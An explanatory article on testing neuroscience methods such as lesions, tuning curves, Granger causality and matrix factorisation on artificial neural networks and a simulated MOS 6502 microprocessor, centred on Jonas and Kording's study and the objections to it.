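# Neuroscience methods applied to artificial neural networks and microprocessors

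## The methods, the systems and what counts as understanding

To find out how a brain works, neuroscientists typically damage a part and see which ability suffers, record from single cells, compare patterns of activity across many cells, or trace the wiring. Nobody has a complete and correct account of any large brain to check the results against. Some researchers have therefore applied the same methods to artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are made of many simple connected elements, and to a microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Researchers can measure every part of these systems. For the microprocessor, engineers also have the ground truth, a correct account of how the system works that does not depend on the method under test.

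In these studies neuroscience supplies the tools, which reverses the usual pattern. Renato Duarte's citation analysis, in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), suggests that neuroscience borrows mostly tools from artificial intelligence, while much of what artificial intelligence borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts.

### Four methods and what they take for granted

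A lesion is damage to one part of a system; people who work on artificial networks usually say ablation. The researcher disables the part, or finds a patient in whom a stroke has done so, and records which behaviours fail. If speech fails but vision does not, it is natural to infer that the part contributes to speech. *Remembrance of things perceived*, an article on adding brain-like functions to artificial networks, notes that much of the early knowledge of brain function came from such "experiments of nature". The inference assumes that parts have separable jobs, that the tested behaviour depends on only a few of those jobs at once, and that the rest of the system carries on as before. The reasoning can also be circular, as in the article's example, where the cerebellum's job is defined as whatever people without a cerebellum cannot do. The article argues that researchers can avoid this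 by starting from a theory of how the task divides into steps.

A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against some property of the stimulus or the output, such as brightness, the angle of a bar or an animal's position in a room. A unit is the smallest element that a method treats as one thing, whether a neuron, a transistor or an artificial neuron. A unit that responds much more strongly to one class of input than to the others has high selectivity. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel charted the visual cortex of cats by recording single cells in the 1960s, and the method has been central to neuroscience since. Researchers who use it infer a unit's function from the variable its activity tracks. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, point out that this leaves much room for error, because a neuron can show tuning to a quantity whether it calculates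 that quantity or sits upstream or downstream of the calculation.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares patterns of activity across many units. The researcher presents a set of stimuli, records the units' responses and calculates the distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli. These distances form a dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then does the same with a second system and measures how closely the two matrices agree. This makes it possible to compare a monkey's cortex with an artificial network without matching individual neurons to artificial units. Agreement means that pairs of stimuli that produce similar responses in one system tend to do so in the other. Concluding that the systems also process the stimuli in a similar way requires assuming that the distances reflect the computation and that the stimuli are varied enough to distinguish between competing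 explanations.

Connectomics maps which units connect to which. The complete map is called a connectome, or a netlist in chip engineering. Researchers hope to infer function from this structure, which assumes that the map includes whatever matters about each unit and connection. A chip's map very nearly does, because engineers know exactly how a transistor turns input into output. A map of neurons usually lacks that information. Jonas and Kording list neurotransmitter and ion channel types among the things that current techniques cannot reconstruct for every cell. Even a full map may not explain how the system works. Biologists know every cell and connection of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) still consider the understanding of how that structure produces the worm's behaviour incomplete.

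### Brains, chips and artificial networks

How safe these assumptions are depends on the substrate, the physical or computational stuff of which a system consists.

| | Brain | Microprocessor | Artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of unit | Neurons of hundreds of types, often with very many inputs | Transistors with three terminals, almost all alike | Artificial neurons: a weighted sum of inputs, passed through a simple non-linear function |
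| Noise | Several sources of randomness | None in normal operation | None unless the programmer adds it |
| Redundancy | High; different circuits can produce the same behaviour | Low; one wiring error can cause a fault | Varies; many units often share the work |
| Designed or learned | Evolved, then shaped by growth and learning | Designed by engineers | Layout designed, connection strengths learned |
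| What researchers can observe and alter | Usually a sample of cells, with limited means of intervention | Everything, in simulation | Everything, including the course of training |
| Ground truth | None for the whole system | Complete | Complete for the arithmetic, usually missing for the procedure |

Brains and microprocessors differ most in their units. A neuron that signals when a maggot's body has stretched too far has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), and neurons signal in graded ways as well as by firing or staying silent. The two systems differ almost as much in their origins. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* notes that a designer specifies each transistor's connections exactly. Engineers also build from a small stock of standard circuits, such as adders, filters and amplifiers. *Where are the cores in this thing?*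 argues that researchers can work out these circuits from voltage recordings, but can do the same for only a few simple neural operations.

Jonas and Kording also observe that brains and processors both consist of many simpler units, work on several timescales, hold information over time and have somewhat specialised modules arranged in a hierarchy. They think most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse than the brain.

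Anyone who has an artificial network's file can read every connection strength and recompute every unit's activity. But a learning algorithm set those strengths, and no engineer wrote down the procedure the network carries out. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out that procedure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field's results as partial explanations of processes simpler than the high-level abilities of language models.

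### Three levels, and the sum of two numbers

Someone can know everything about a system at one level of analysis and very little at another. In the standard account, published in 1982, the computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three such levels: what problem a system solves and why, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out.

At the computational level, a cash register that adds 27 and 15 maps a pair of numbers to their sum. Addition is the right operation for a shop because customers expect the order of the goods to make no difference to the bill, buying nothing to cost nothing, and returning an item to cancel its price. None of this depends on how the register represents the numbers or calculates the sum.

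The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and the steps for combining them. To add 27 and 15 in decimal, one adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and adds the tens to reach 42. A chip adds the same numbers in binary, 11011 plus 01111 equals 101010, with each one-bit adder passing a carry to the next. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a quite different procedure in three mid-sized language models. The models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve that winds round as it climbs, and combine the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the answer, rather as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. The paper checked this account by intervening on the models' internal activity.

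The implementation level consists of gears, transistors, stored connection strengths or a child's pencil marks. The child and the cash register may follow the same steps in different materials, while the cash register and the language model solve the same problem by different steps. A finding at one level therefore settles little at the others. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

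Confusing levels can also lead to disputes about what a network is doing. Several groups analysed small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, and came to different accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to comparisons that mixed levels. It reports that the circuits differed but shared a single, more abstract solution, which it places at Marr's computational level while calling it an algorithm. This suggests that the borders between levels are less clear in practice than in the cash register example. The scheme has still remained useful, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to sort the cognitive science tools that might help to explain current AI models.

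Most neuroscientists want an answer at the middle level. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) describes the usual aim as a simplified account of how a system transforms information, which scientists can use to reason about the system and predict the results of new experiments. But lesions, recordings and wiring maps start at the physical level, so researchers have to infer the middle level from them.

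### Lazebnik's radio and the tests of understanding

The idea of checking that inference on a machine came from cell biology, in Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik worked on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. The field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and he had come to suspect that more facts were bringing less understanding. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to try an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, similar to the number of molecules in a reasonably complex signalling pathway, and like such a pathway it converted one kind of signal into another.

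The biologists in the essay know only that the box is supposed to play music. They obtain a large supply of working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles and pick out the ones that malfunction. A lucky postdoc finds a wire whose loss silences the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which receives the name Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere shows that some radios play perfectly well without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that decides which of the objects a radio needs. (The objects are presumably two aerials for different wavebands.)

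Each of these findings could be true and repeatable, but Lazebnik asks whether the finished catalogue would help anyone repair the radio. Sometimes it would. If a part that is red in working radios is black and smells of burnt paint, replacing it with a new red one will probably fix the radio. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, and neither their appearance nor their connections will show this. An engineer can diagnose such a fault because circuit diagrams follow fixed rules and include quantities, and Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a similar formal language.

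Repair is one test of understanding. Jonas and Kording describe a stricter version, which requires knowing a part's inputs, transformation and outputs exactly enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Plain repair is an easier test, and one can pass it without understanding the system. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines brain researchers who come upon a computer. One tapes electrodes to the motherboard. Others photograph the heat from the parts, compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose that fault in other computers. A physiologist finds a spot in the processor that is active for certain numbers and calls it a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and establishes that the video card is necessary for video. The group can now diagnose some faults but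 still cannot explain how a computer works.

Predicting what an intervention will do is a harder test. For artificial networks, where there is no known procedure to compare with, Lindsay recommends deriving a hypothesis from the analysis, then devising and running an experiment that would expose it if false. Success at predicting ordinary recordings is much weaker evidence, as Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) showed in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*. They built a Lego robot with two ultrasonic "eyes" that sent its signals to a dish of living cortical neurons, and a computer steered the robot according to the order in which eight of those neurons first fired. The robot avoided obstacles for 1,500 seconds. The team then tested a hypothesis that a physiologist might hold, that the information lies in the total rate of firing, regardless of which neuron fires. A statistical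 classifier trained on that total distinguished left from right with an accuracy of about 0.9. But the hypothesis was wrong, because although the firing rate carried the information, the steering rule the team had written did not use it. Swapping the neurons' identities while leaving the total activity unchanged could have exposed the mistake, since the robot should then steer wrongly.

A researcher may pass both tests and still lack an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues insist that understanding something takes more than describing it or knowing how to change it. The remaining test is to state the steps by which the system gets from input to output. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) similarly distinguishes research that narrows down where and when a mechanism operates from research that establishes how organised interactions between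 parts produce the computation.

Matteo Carandini had argued for work at this middle level in a 2012 editorial, from which Brown took the premise of his tale. xcorr's *Big ideas* (2012), a neuroscience blog post, summarises the argument: an investigator cannot learn what a computer does from its hardware or the visible behaviour of its software, but can from its algorithms, programming languages and operating systems. Carandini proposed to look for their counterparts in the brain by recording many neurons in several regions during a well-defined behaviour. The blogger liked the goal but doubted the method, because most analyses of such recordings were still the ones people had long used on single cells.

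Lazebnik and Brown wrote their fictional researchers to fail, so their stories are arguments and cannot count as evidence about the methods. Lazebnik holds that an approach which is inefficient on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one, but that is reasonable only if the approach does not depend on something that cells have and radios lack. Lindsay's version of this condition is that a test system need not work like a brain, but it must not violate the assumptions built into the method. Jonas and Kording ran an actual experiment, applying lesions, tuning curves and other standard analyses to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I.

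## Neuroscience methods applied to the MOS 6502 microprocessor

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem behind the experiment as circular, because researchers need the right data to tell whether an algorithm is useful and a tested algorithm to tell whether the data are useful. He writes that the goal was to highlight some deficiencies of current techniques. He and Kording applied each method in its standard form.

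### The chip and its simulation

A small team at MOS Technology designed the 6502, which went on sale in 1975 and powered the Apple I and Apple II. A nearly identical version with fewer pins, the 6507, ran the Atari Video Computer System, a games console. The designers laid the chip out by hand. Their paper designs are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, a blog post on the chip's history, so anyone who wanted to simulate the chip had to recover the wiring from the silicon.

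Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman reconstructed the 6502's circuit from photographs in a project called Visual6502. They dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the surface through a microscope. Then they stripped a chip down to its lowest layer, photographed it again, and traced every physical layer as a set of polygons. Simple rules determine where overlapping shapes form a connection or a transistor, so a computer could derive the netlist directly from the drawing. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) report only eight errors among more than 20,000 components, all of which they corrected. Researchers who map brains also trace structures in microscope images, but they are much less certain what they have traced.

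The netlist contains 3,510 transistors. Each is a switch that connects two of its terminals when the voltage at the third, the gate, is high. *Intel x86 documentation has more pages* (2013), another blog post, explains that the usual figure leaves out a further 1,018 transistors that act as resistors. These pull a wire up to a high voltage unless a switch pulls it down. The photographs did not capture the layer that identifies them, so the Visual6502 team inferred them from the circuit. Jonas and Kording analysed only the 3,510 switches.

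The team also reconstructed the Television Interface Adaptor, the chip that produces the Atari's picture, and the two simulated chips together can run the original games. Jonas and Kording used an optimised simulator that runs about 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with at least a million on the real chip. It outputs the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, roughly 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which produced more than 250 frames per game, and treated each game as a "behaviour" of an organism. They dropped a fourth game, Asteroids, because it did not reliably produce a picture.

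Nobody played these games, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick. The behaviour studied was a game starting up and displaying its opening images.

### What a correct account contains

Computer science students learn how a processor works from the top down. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Each instruction either changes the processor's internal state or exchanges data with the outside. A few registers hold the internal state, each storing one byte (eight binary digits).

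When an instruction adds the contents of two registers, the decoder turns the instruction's code into control signals that connect the registers to the arithmetic logic unit and set that unit to addition. The core of the 6502's decoder is a grid with 2,751 positions for transistors. *Intel x86 documentation has more pages* counts 649 filled positions. The pattern of filled and empty positions determines which signals each instruction switches on.

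The arithmetic logic unit adds bytes with a chain of one-bit adders. Each adder's sum output is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs (two digits and a carry) are 1, and its carry output is 1 if at least two of them are. An adder can be built from a handful of logic gates. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and can be built from a few transistors.

This account hardly mentions individual transistors and doesn't mention Donkey Kong at all. The useful units of explanation are registers, decoders and adders, and each level explains the one above it. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the standard analyses would lead towards such a hierarchy.

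### Sorting transistors by their wiring

The simulation depends on the chip's connectome, but whether the connectome also reveals function is a separate question. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (Jonas and Kording, 2015) presents a method that sorts units into types using their connections and positions, and applies it to the mouse retina, *C. elegans* and part of the 6502.

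The method is a stochastic block model. It assumes that every unit belongs to one of several hidden types, and that the chance of a connection between two units depends only on their types and the distance between them. In the basic version, a unit of type *m* and a unit of type *n* at distance *d* connect with probability

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min) / (1 + exp((d − μ_mn) / λ_mn))

Here μ_mn is the distance at which the probability has fallen halfway from its maximum to its minimum, and λ_mn sets how gradual the fall is. The minimum stays slightly above zero to allow for mistakes in the data. The researcher does not fix the number of types in advance. A unit is more likely to join a type that already has many members, but it always has some chance of starting a new one. The algorithm moves randomly through many groupings and returns one that accounts well for the observed connections.

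Jonas and Kording identified by eye a region of the chip that contains three registers, X, Y and S. The photographs did not show which of a transistor's two switched terminals was the source and which was the drain, so the researchers labelled these terminals C1 and C2. They then built six connection tables, one for each pairing of terminals, such as gate to C1. The model divided the transistors into several groups. One contained the "clocked" transistors, which store a digital state. Two consisted mostly of transistors with a terminal connected to ground, which serve as inverters, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled whether the registers took data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

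In 2015 the two researchers presented these groups as types that a computer architect would recognise. Two years later they called the same result superficially impressive, pointing out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor and that the groups reflect a complicated mixture of local and global wiring. The two verdicts can be reconciled. Storing a bit and inverting a signal are different uses of the same part, and a list of uses is real knowledge about the circuit. But a neuroscientist who found such groups in brain tissue would probably take them for cell types and expect them to differ in chemistry or shape, although the groups on the chip do not differ in these ways.

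The algorithm also did not label the groups it found. Jonas and Kording identified the inverters and the clocked transistors by looking them up in the chip's schematics, and no equivalent schematics exist for a brain. For the retina, they could calculate how well the algorithm's groups matched those of human anatomists, but they gave no such score for the chip. The retinal groups matched the anatomists' broad classes well but were coarser than their full list of 71 types. The model also assumes that separate types exist. It performed poorly on artificial data in which units varied continuously, because it had to represent a continuum with discrete groups.

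A netlist also does not show which transistors influence which others, because it records connections but not the direction from cause to effect. Wang and Kording (2022) needed this information for *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, so they returned to the simulator, disturbed the transistors one at a time and watched the rest. When they disturbed transistor 134 at one point in a game, no other transistor changed, despite the wires leading from it.

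### Disabling one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording used the simulator to lesion each of the 3,510 transistors separately, which biologists are only beginning to do with neurons in simple animals. After disabling a transistor, they started each game and counted it as failed if the chip did not draw the first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all three games | 1,560 | 44% |
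| Stops two games | 200 | 6% |
| Stops one game | 186 | 5% |
| Stops none | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

By the ordinary logic of lesion studies, each of the 186 transistors in the third row would be specialised for one behaviour, because losing it abolishes that behaviour and spares the other two. In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote, tongue in cheek, that one might call these transistors "uniquely responsible" for a game, and that perhaps there was a Donkey Kong transistor. The published version uses "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can show.

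Even that wording holds only for these three games, and Jonas and Kording call the finding grossly misleading. The transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of addition, that any program may use. The games run on the same circuitry but differ in their instructions and data. If only one of the three games needs a certain operation before its first frame, a fault in that operation will stop only that game. A fourth game would probably need different operations, which would change the list of "specialised" transistors.

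Although the paper describes removing transistors, each lesion forced a transistor's input high, so the transistor stayed on permanently. This is more like making a neuron fire constantly than removing it. A transistor stuck on may hold a wire at a low voltage, whereas a missing transistor would leave the wire free to rise, so removing transistors could well have produced a different list.

The test checked only whether these games reached their first frame. The 1,565 transistors whose loss stopped nothing therefore include any that matter only after that frame, or only when a player moves the joystick. They presumably also include any whose failure would spoil the picture without preventing it. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly half the chip is idle.

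Wang and Kording's later experiments showed that the effect of disturbing a transistor also depends on timing. Transistor 452 is linked to a wire that serves the clock circuitry. Disturbing it at one moment changed many other transistors within half a clock cycle, but doing so at two earlier moments changed only a few or almost none. A permanent lesion combines the effects at all such moments into a single result.

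The causal claims in the table are still sound. Forcing any of those 1,560 transistors on does stop all three games, and someone who wanted to protect the chip from damage could use the list. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas calls the distance between knowing this and understanding how the transistor helps to compute "incredibly vast". Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says in the same article that his field also assigns functions to brain areas without knowing how the brain computes them. Jonas and Kording grant that a larger lesion, such as knocking out the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, but they regard localisation at any scale as only a first step.

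### Tuning to the brightness of a pixel

To apply the recording methods, Jonas and Kording needed an equivalent of nerve impulses, so they defined a "spike" as a transistor switching from off to on. When they plotted the spikes of ten transistors over time, the result looked surprisingly like recordings from neurons, though they had chosen transistors whose spike rates varied enough to make the plot informative.

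They then calculated a tuning curve for every transistor, showing how its spiking varied with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They calculated each pixel's brightness from its colour, counted the transistor's spikes over the preceding 100 time steps, and averaged the counts for each level of brightness. They used Space Invaders because it sampled the range of brightness most evenly, but each game displays only a few colours, so each curve has only a few points. They measured how well each curve fitted a single bell shape and sorted the curves by eye into "simple" and "complex", terms neuroscientists also use for two classes of cell in the visual cortex.

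A few transistors were strongly tuned. Jonas and Kording show five of them and report that none is directly related to the brightness of the pixel. They suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. Suppose the program runs one routine while it draws a dark part of the screen and another while it draws a bright part. Any transistor that is more active during the second routine will then appear to be tuned to bright pixels, whatever its function.

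The curves accurately describe what the transistors did during Space Invaders, so better recordings would not have corrected the mistake. The mistake comes from choosing brightness as the variable, and an experimenter who did not know that the processor runs instructions would have had no reason to choose anything else. The number of transistors adds to the risk, because some of the 3,510 are likely to track almost any quantity that changes slowly during a game. The analysis included no comparison with a quantity known to be irrelevant.

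Jonas and Kording concede that tuning curves are arguably better suited to brains, where areas seem more strongly modular. They add that this modularity may be an illusion, because studies that looked closely at single areas have found very mixed responses.

### Correlations and "brain waves"

Analyzing many transistors together produced results even more like those found in neuroscience. Jonas and Kording recorded 64 transistors, chosen at random from those with near-average firing rates, during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. The pattern of active and inactive transistors at each moment forms a "spike word". Most pairs of transistors were very weakly correlated, which suggests that one could treat them as independent. To test this, the researchers shuffled the data in a way that would have made no difference if the transistors were independent. The distribution of the number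 of transistors active at once changed greatly.

The two findings are compatible because weak correlations add up. If every pair among *n* units has correlation *r*, the variance of the number active at once is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent units. For example, with 64 units and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is about four times as large.

Neuroscientists had reported the same combination in nerve tissue and hoped it would reveal how neurons interact. The interactions on the chip are already known and very simple, with transistors switching one another on and off by fixed rules. Yet the chip's statistics were remarkably similar to those from nerve tissue, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish the two kinds of interaction.

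Jonas and Kording next imitated the local field potential, the summed electrical activity that an electrode picks up from surrounding tissue. They chose five sites on the chip: two parts of the decoder, part of the registers, part of the accumulator (the register that receives the results of arithmetic) and the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero). At each site they added up the switching of nearby transistors, giving less weight to those further away, and smoothed the result over time. The weighting spread over 500 micrometres, about an eighth of the chip's width.

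They then calculated each signal's power at each frequency. The power fell off with frequency roughly as a power law, as it does in brain recordings, and different regions of the chip had different rhythms. Some neuroscientists treat a power law as strong evidence of self-organised criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself near a tipping point. Others have suggested that rhythms specific to a region offer clues to what it computes and how it communicates.

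Neither reading is right for the chip. Its activity has periodic components because programs repeat and a clock drives the whole device, but the particular frequencies and their locations are by-products. There is also little reason to think that a processor is in a critical state. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks. The smooth spectrum also undermines the idea that a rich mixture of frequencies is evidence of many different biological mechanisms, since the chip produces such a mixture with a single kind of element.

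The chip's spectrum only approximately resembles the brain's. The researchers calculated the spectra from windows of 256 samples, which cover a frequency range of about 128 to 1, a narrow range for establishing a power law. Smoothing a signal also removes power at high frequencies, so some of the decline there comes from the procedure. This weakens the claim that the chip's spectrum matches a brain's, but it supports the warning, because similar processing is routine in neuroscience.

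### Granger causality

Neuroscientists often want to know which region drives which, and one common tool is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. The idea is to test whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. For two signals X and Y, the researcher fits two models of Y. The first uses only Y's own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_kY(t−k) + e(t)

The second adds the past of X:

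Y(t) = a′₁Y(t−1) + … + a′_kY(t−k) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_kX(t−k) + u(t)

Here e and u are the prediction errors. If u has a smaller variance than e, X "Granger-causes" Y, and the usual measure of strength is the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances. Jonas and Kording used the conditional version, which includes the past of all the other recorded regions in both models. This guards against false results when a third region drives both X and Y, but only if that region was also recorded.

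They cut the five field potentials into 100 one-millisecond trials for each game. They tried values from 1 to 31 for the number of past steps, *k*, and chose 20, where a standard score that balances fit against complexity stopped improving. The table compares the main results with the known circuit.

| Influence | Granger analysis | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder on status bits | Present | Real |
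| Registers on accumulator | Present | Real |
| Decoder on registers | Present | Plausible, since the decoder's signals control the registers |
| One part of the decoder on the other | Present in Donkey Kong | False; the parts work independently |
| Accumulator on registers | Absent in Pitfall | Real |

The results contain true arrows and one false arrow, and they omit one true arrow. Nothing in the output identifies these errors. The false arrow probably arose because both parts of the decoder receive the same stream of instructions. If one part reacts slightly earlier, its past activity helps predict the other's, even though neither affects the other. The conditional version could not correct for this shared input because the field potentials did not include the incoming instruction as a separate signal.

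Wang and Kording later measured how often such inferences fail for the effect of one transistor on another. To establish the ground truth, they disturbed each transistor, compared the next half clock cycle with an undisturbed run, and counted a transistor as affected if it differed between the two. Many transistors had identical histories over such short stretches, so they kept only one from each identical set. In the first stretch of Donkey Kong, about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal.

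They then scored several methods that use only the undisturbed recordings. A simple, pairwise form of Granger causality had an average probability of 0.81 of ranking a causal pair above a non-causal one. But when fewer than one pair in a hundred is causal, even a small rate of false alarms can produce far more false findings than true ones. Average precision reflects the share of correct pairs among those a method picks out. On this measure, Granger causality averaged 0.13, as did ordinary correlation, which ignores the order of events. Both results are well above chance, but most of the pairs that either method identifies as causal are not.

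### Six components for the whole chip

Neuroscientists can now record most of the neurons in some small animals at once, and Jonas and Kording similarly recorded all 3,510 transistors in the 6502. The raw map shows that some transistors are more active than others and that the rhythm of activity differs between games, but it is hard to learn anything more from it. Researchers usually analyze such data with dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of many units with a few underlying signals.

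The analysis used non-negative matrix factorisation. The recording forms a table X with one row per transistor and one column per time step. The algorithm searches for two smaller tables without negative numbers, W and H, whose product is as close as possible to X. W gives how strongly each transistor takes part in each component, and H gives how active each component is at each time step. With six components and 100,000 time steps, this replaces 351 million numbers with about 621,000. Because nothing can be negative, components can only add to one another, so they often resemble parts of a whole.

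Jonas and Kording chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then correlated each component with 25 signals of known purpose inside the chip and displayed the matches that were easiest to interpret. Two components followed the clock, one for each of its opposite phases. Another followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

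All three matches are correct. The 6502 has a two-phase clock, and switching between reading and writing is an important part of its work. This is the most successful of the analyses, and the researchers accept that the population activity encodes these variables, but they deny that the result gives much insight into how the chip processes information. The clock ticks the same way whatever program is running, and its signal is strong because much of the chip switches in step with it. A method that extracts whatever accounts for the most activity will find such a signal before it finds the result of a single addition, which affects only a few transistors for a moment even though the whole game may depend on it.

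The matches were selected from 150 correlations between six components and 25 signals, so a few striking ones are to be expected even without a close relation, although the matches with the clock look too regular to be accidents. A bigger problem for applying the method to a brain is that neuroscientists don't have a comparable list of internal signals. Jonas and Kording recognised the read-write component because they had the read-write signal to compare it with. Neuroscientists have to compare their components with whatever they can measure from outside, such as a stimulus or a movement, and they usually take a good match as a sign that the brain represents that variable.

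### What was missing and how to find it

These results show which transistors the games need, that some groups of transistors have similar wiring, that the chip has a two-phase clock and alternates between reading and writing, and that activity in the decoder comes before activity in the status bits. But nothing in them suggests that the chip follows instructions from a stored program, holds numbers in registers or has circuits that add, let alone that those circuits consist of gates and the gates of transistors.

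Researchers who didn't know the chip's design would also have trouble telling the true findings from the false ones. The clock component and the regional rhythms both appear as regular oscillations, but the clock component reflects a working part of the design, while the rhythms are side effects. Jonas and Kording could tell them apart only because they knew the design.

Jonas and Kording conclude that the standard methods reveal interesting structure but do not meaningfully describe the hierarchy of information processing in the chip. They could observe every transistor without noise and collect as much data as they liked, so they infer that current methods may fall short on nervous systems too, however much data neuroscientists collect. In the preprint, they had warned more generally that the methods may not yield meaningful models of the brain, and the published abstract adds the point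 about the amount of data. The inference from chip to brain is the most disputed part of the paper, and Jonas and Kording themselves advise scepticism about generalising from processors. They describe their use of each method as naïve and acknowledge that newer techniques might do better.

Jonas and Kording propose three kinds of improvement. First, experiments should isolate one computation at a time. A lesion would be far more informative if the researcher controlled exactly which code the chip was running, such as a program that repeats one arithmetic operation. Second, researchers should use theory to decide what to look for. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could search for one. Third, methods of analysis should look explicitly for hierarchies or combine data from several processors.

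Slides from a talk about the project, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, suggest improvements to most of the methods. For lesions, they recommend switching parts on and off during targeted instructions. For tuning curves, they recommend running many programs and relating activity to instructions, which the chip actually uses, instead of pixel brightness. Matrix factorisation would need more data, a method that can handle non-linear relations, and far more varied states than the recordings, which covered only games starting up. The block model should be replaced by one that infers nested structure. The slides suggest no improvement for field potentials or Granger causality ("No idea!").

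Several of these proposals require knowledge that the methods were supposed to provide. An experimenter can run targeted instructions only after learning that the chip has instructions, and can search for an adder only with some idea of how the chip represents numbers. Jonas and Kording partly recognise this, writing that people may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment if the brain is simple enough, but that this approach may never converge if it is not. Jonas told Science News that the results were a reason to put more emphasis on testable theories and not to collect large datasets without them.

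Jonas and Kording also suggest testing new methods on processors. Wang and Kording followed this suggestion, using the simulated chip to train a method as well as test it. They trained a neural network on recordings of transistor pairs, made while the chip ran Donkey Kong and labeled with whether one transistor affected the other. They then tested it on transistors and time periods that were not in the training data. Its average precision was 0.48, compared with 0.13 for Granger causality. It did about as well on Pitfall (0.44) and Space Invaders (0.49), although it had not been trained on either game. The recordings therefore contained much more causal information than the standard methods had extracted.

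However, Wang and Kording had to disturb every distinct transistor in each of 320 stretches of recording to get the training answers, and they expect a network trained this way to work only on the kind of system it learned from. The network also outputs only a list of which transistor affects which, so even if every entry were correct, someone would still have to work out which transistors form the adders.

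## Whether a microprocessor is a fair test of the methods

In 2015, a year before the preprint appeared, Jonas presented the chip experiments at a Kavli Foundation workshop at MIT. He told Science News that some people in the audience had had the same idea years earlier but never got around to it, while others said he was taking the analogy much too far and attacking a straw man. Later objections concern the chip, the way Jonas and Kording used the methods, and what they would accept as understanding.

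### Noise, redundancy and evolution

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between the brain and a microprocessor "provocative, but misleading" in the same article. He said that the brain is variable and redundant, and that evolution has made it highly specialised, able to spot an angry face at a glance, for example. He concluded that nobody should expect the methods for understanding one to work on the other.

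Noise and redundancy, however, make a brain harder to study than a chip. Experimenters must average over many trials because of noise, and redundancy hides what a part does because the animal can cope without it. Jonas and Kording add that healthy regions of a brain can take over from damaged ones. Backup circuits and self-repair seem unlikely to make a lesion study more informative.

Specialisation is a better objection, because several of the methods depend on it. A tuning curve is useful if the unit's activity is related to the variable the experimenter chose, and this is more likely in a circuit that evolved to recognise faces than in a chip that will run any program. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the processor, which they think has more in common with *C. elegans* than with a mouse. But they doubt that brain areas are so modular.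 They also point out that brains have strong oscillations, which may act as clock signals, and that a few connections can matter more than most of the activity. They infer from this that there is little reason to expect the methods to be more meaningful on brains. However, the similarities show only that the same mistakes are possible in a brain, not how common they are.

### Hardware that runs software

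Sejnowski also objects that one processor can run any number of programs, while in the brain "the software is the hardware", since learning physically changes the connections. A 2017 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?*, extends this objection with an argument about speed. Electronic circuits are roughly a million times faster than nerve cells, so engineers can use a general-purpose processor and leave the rest to software. If their components were as slow as neurons, they would have to build most functions directly into the circuits. Damage to one place in a brain should therefore tend to remove one particular ability, and the blogger thinks 150 years of clinical cases show that it does. On the chip, by contrast, 89% of the lesions stopped either all three games or none.

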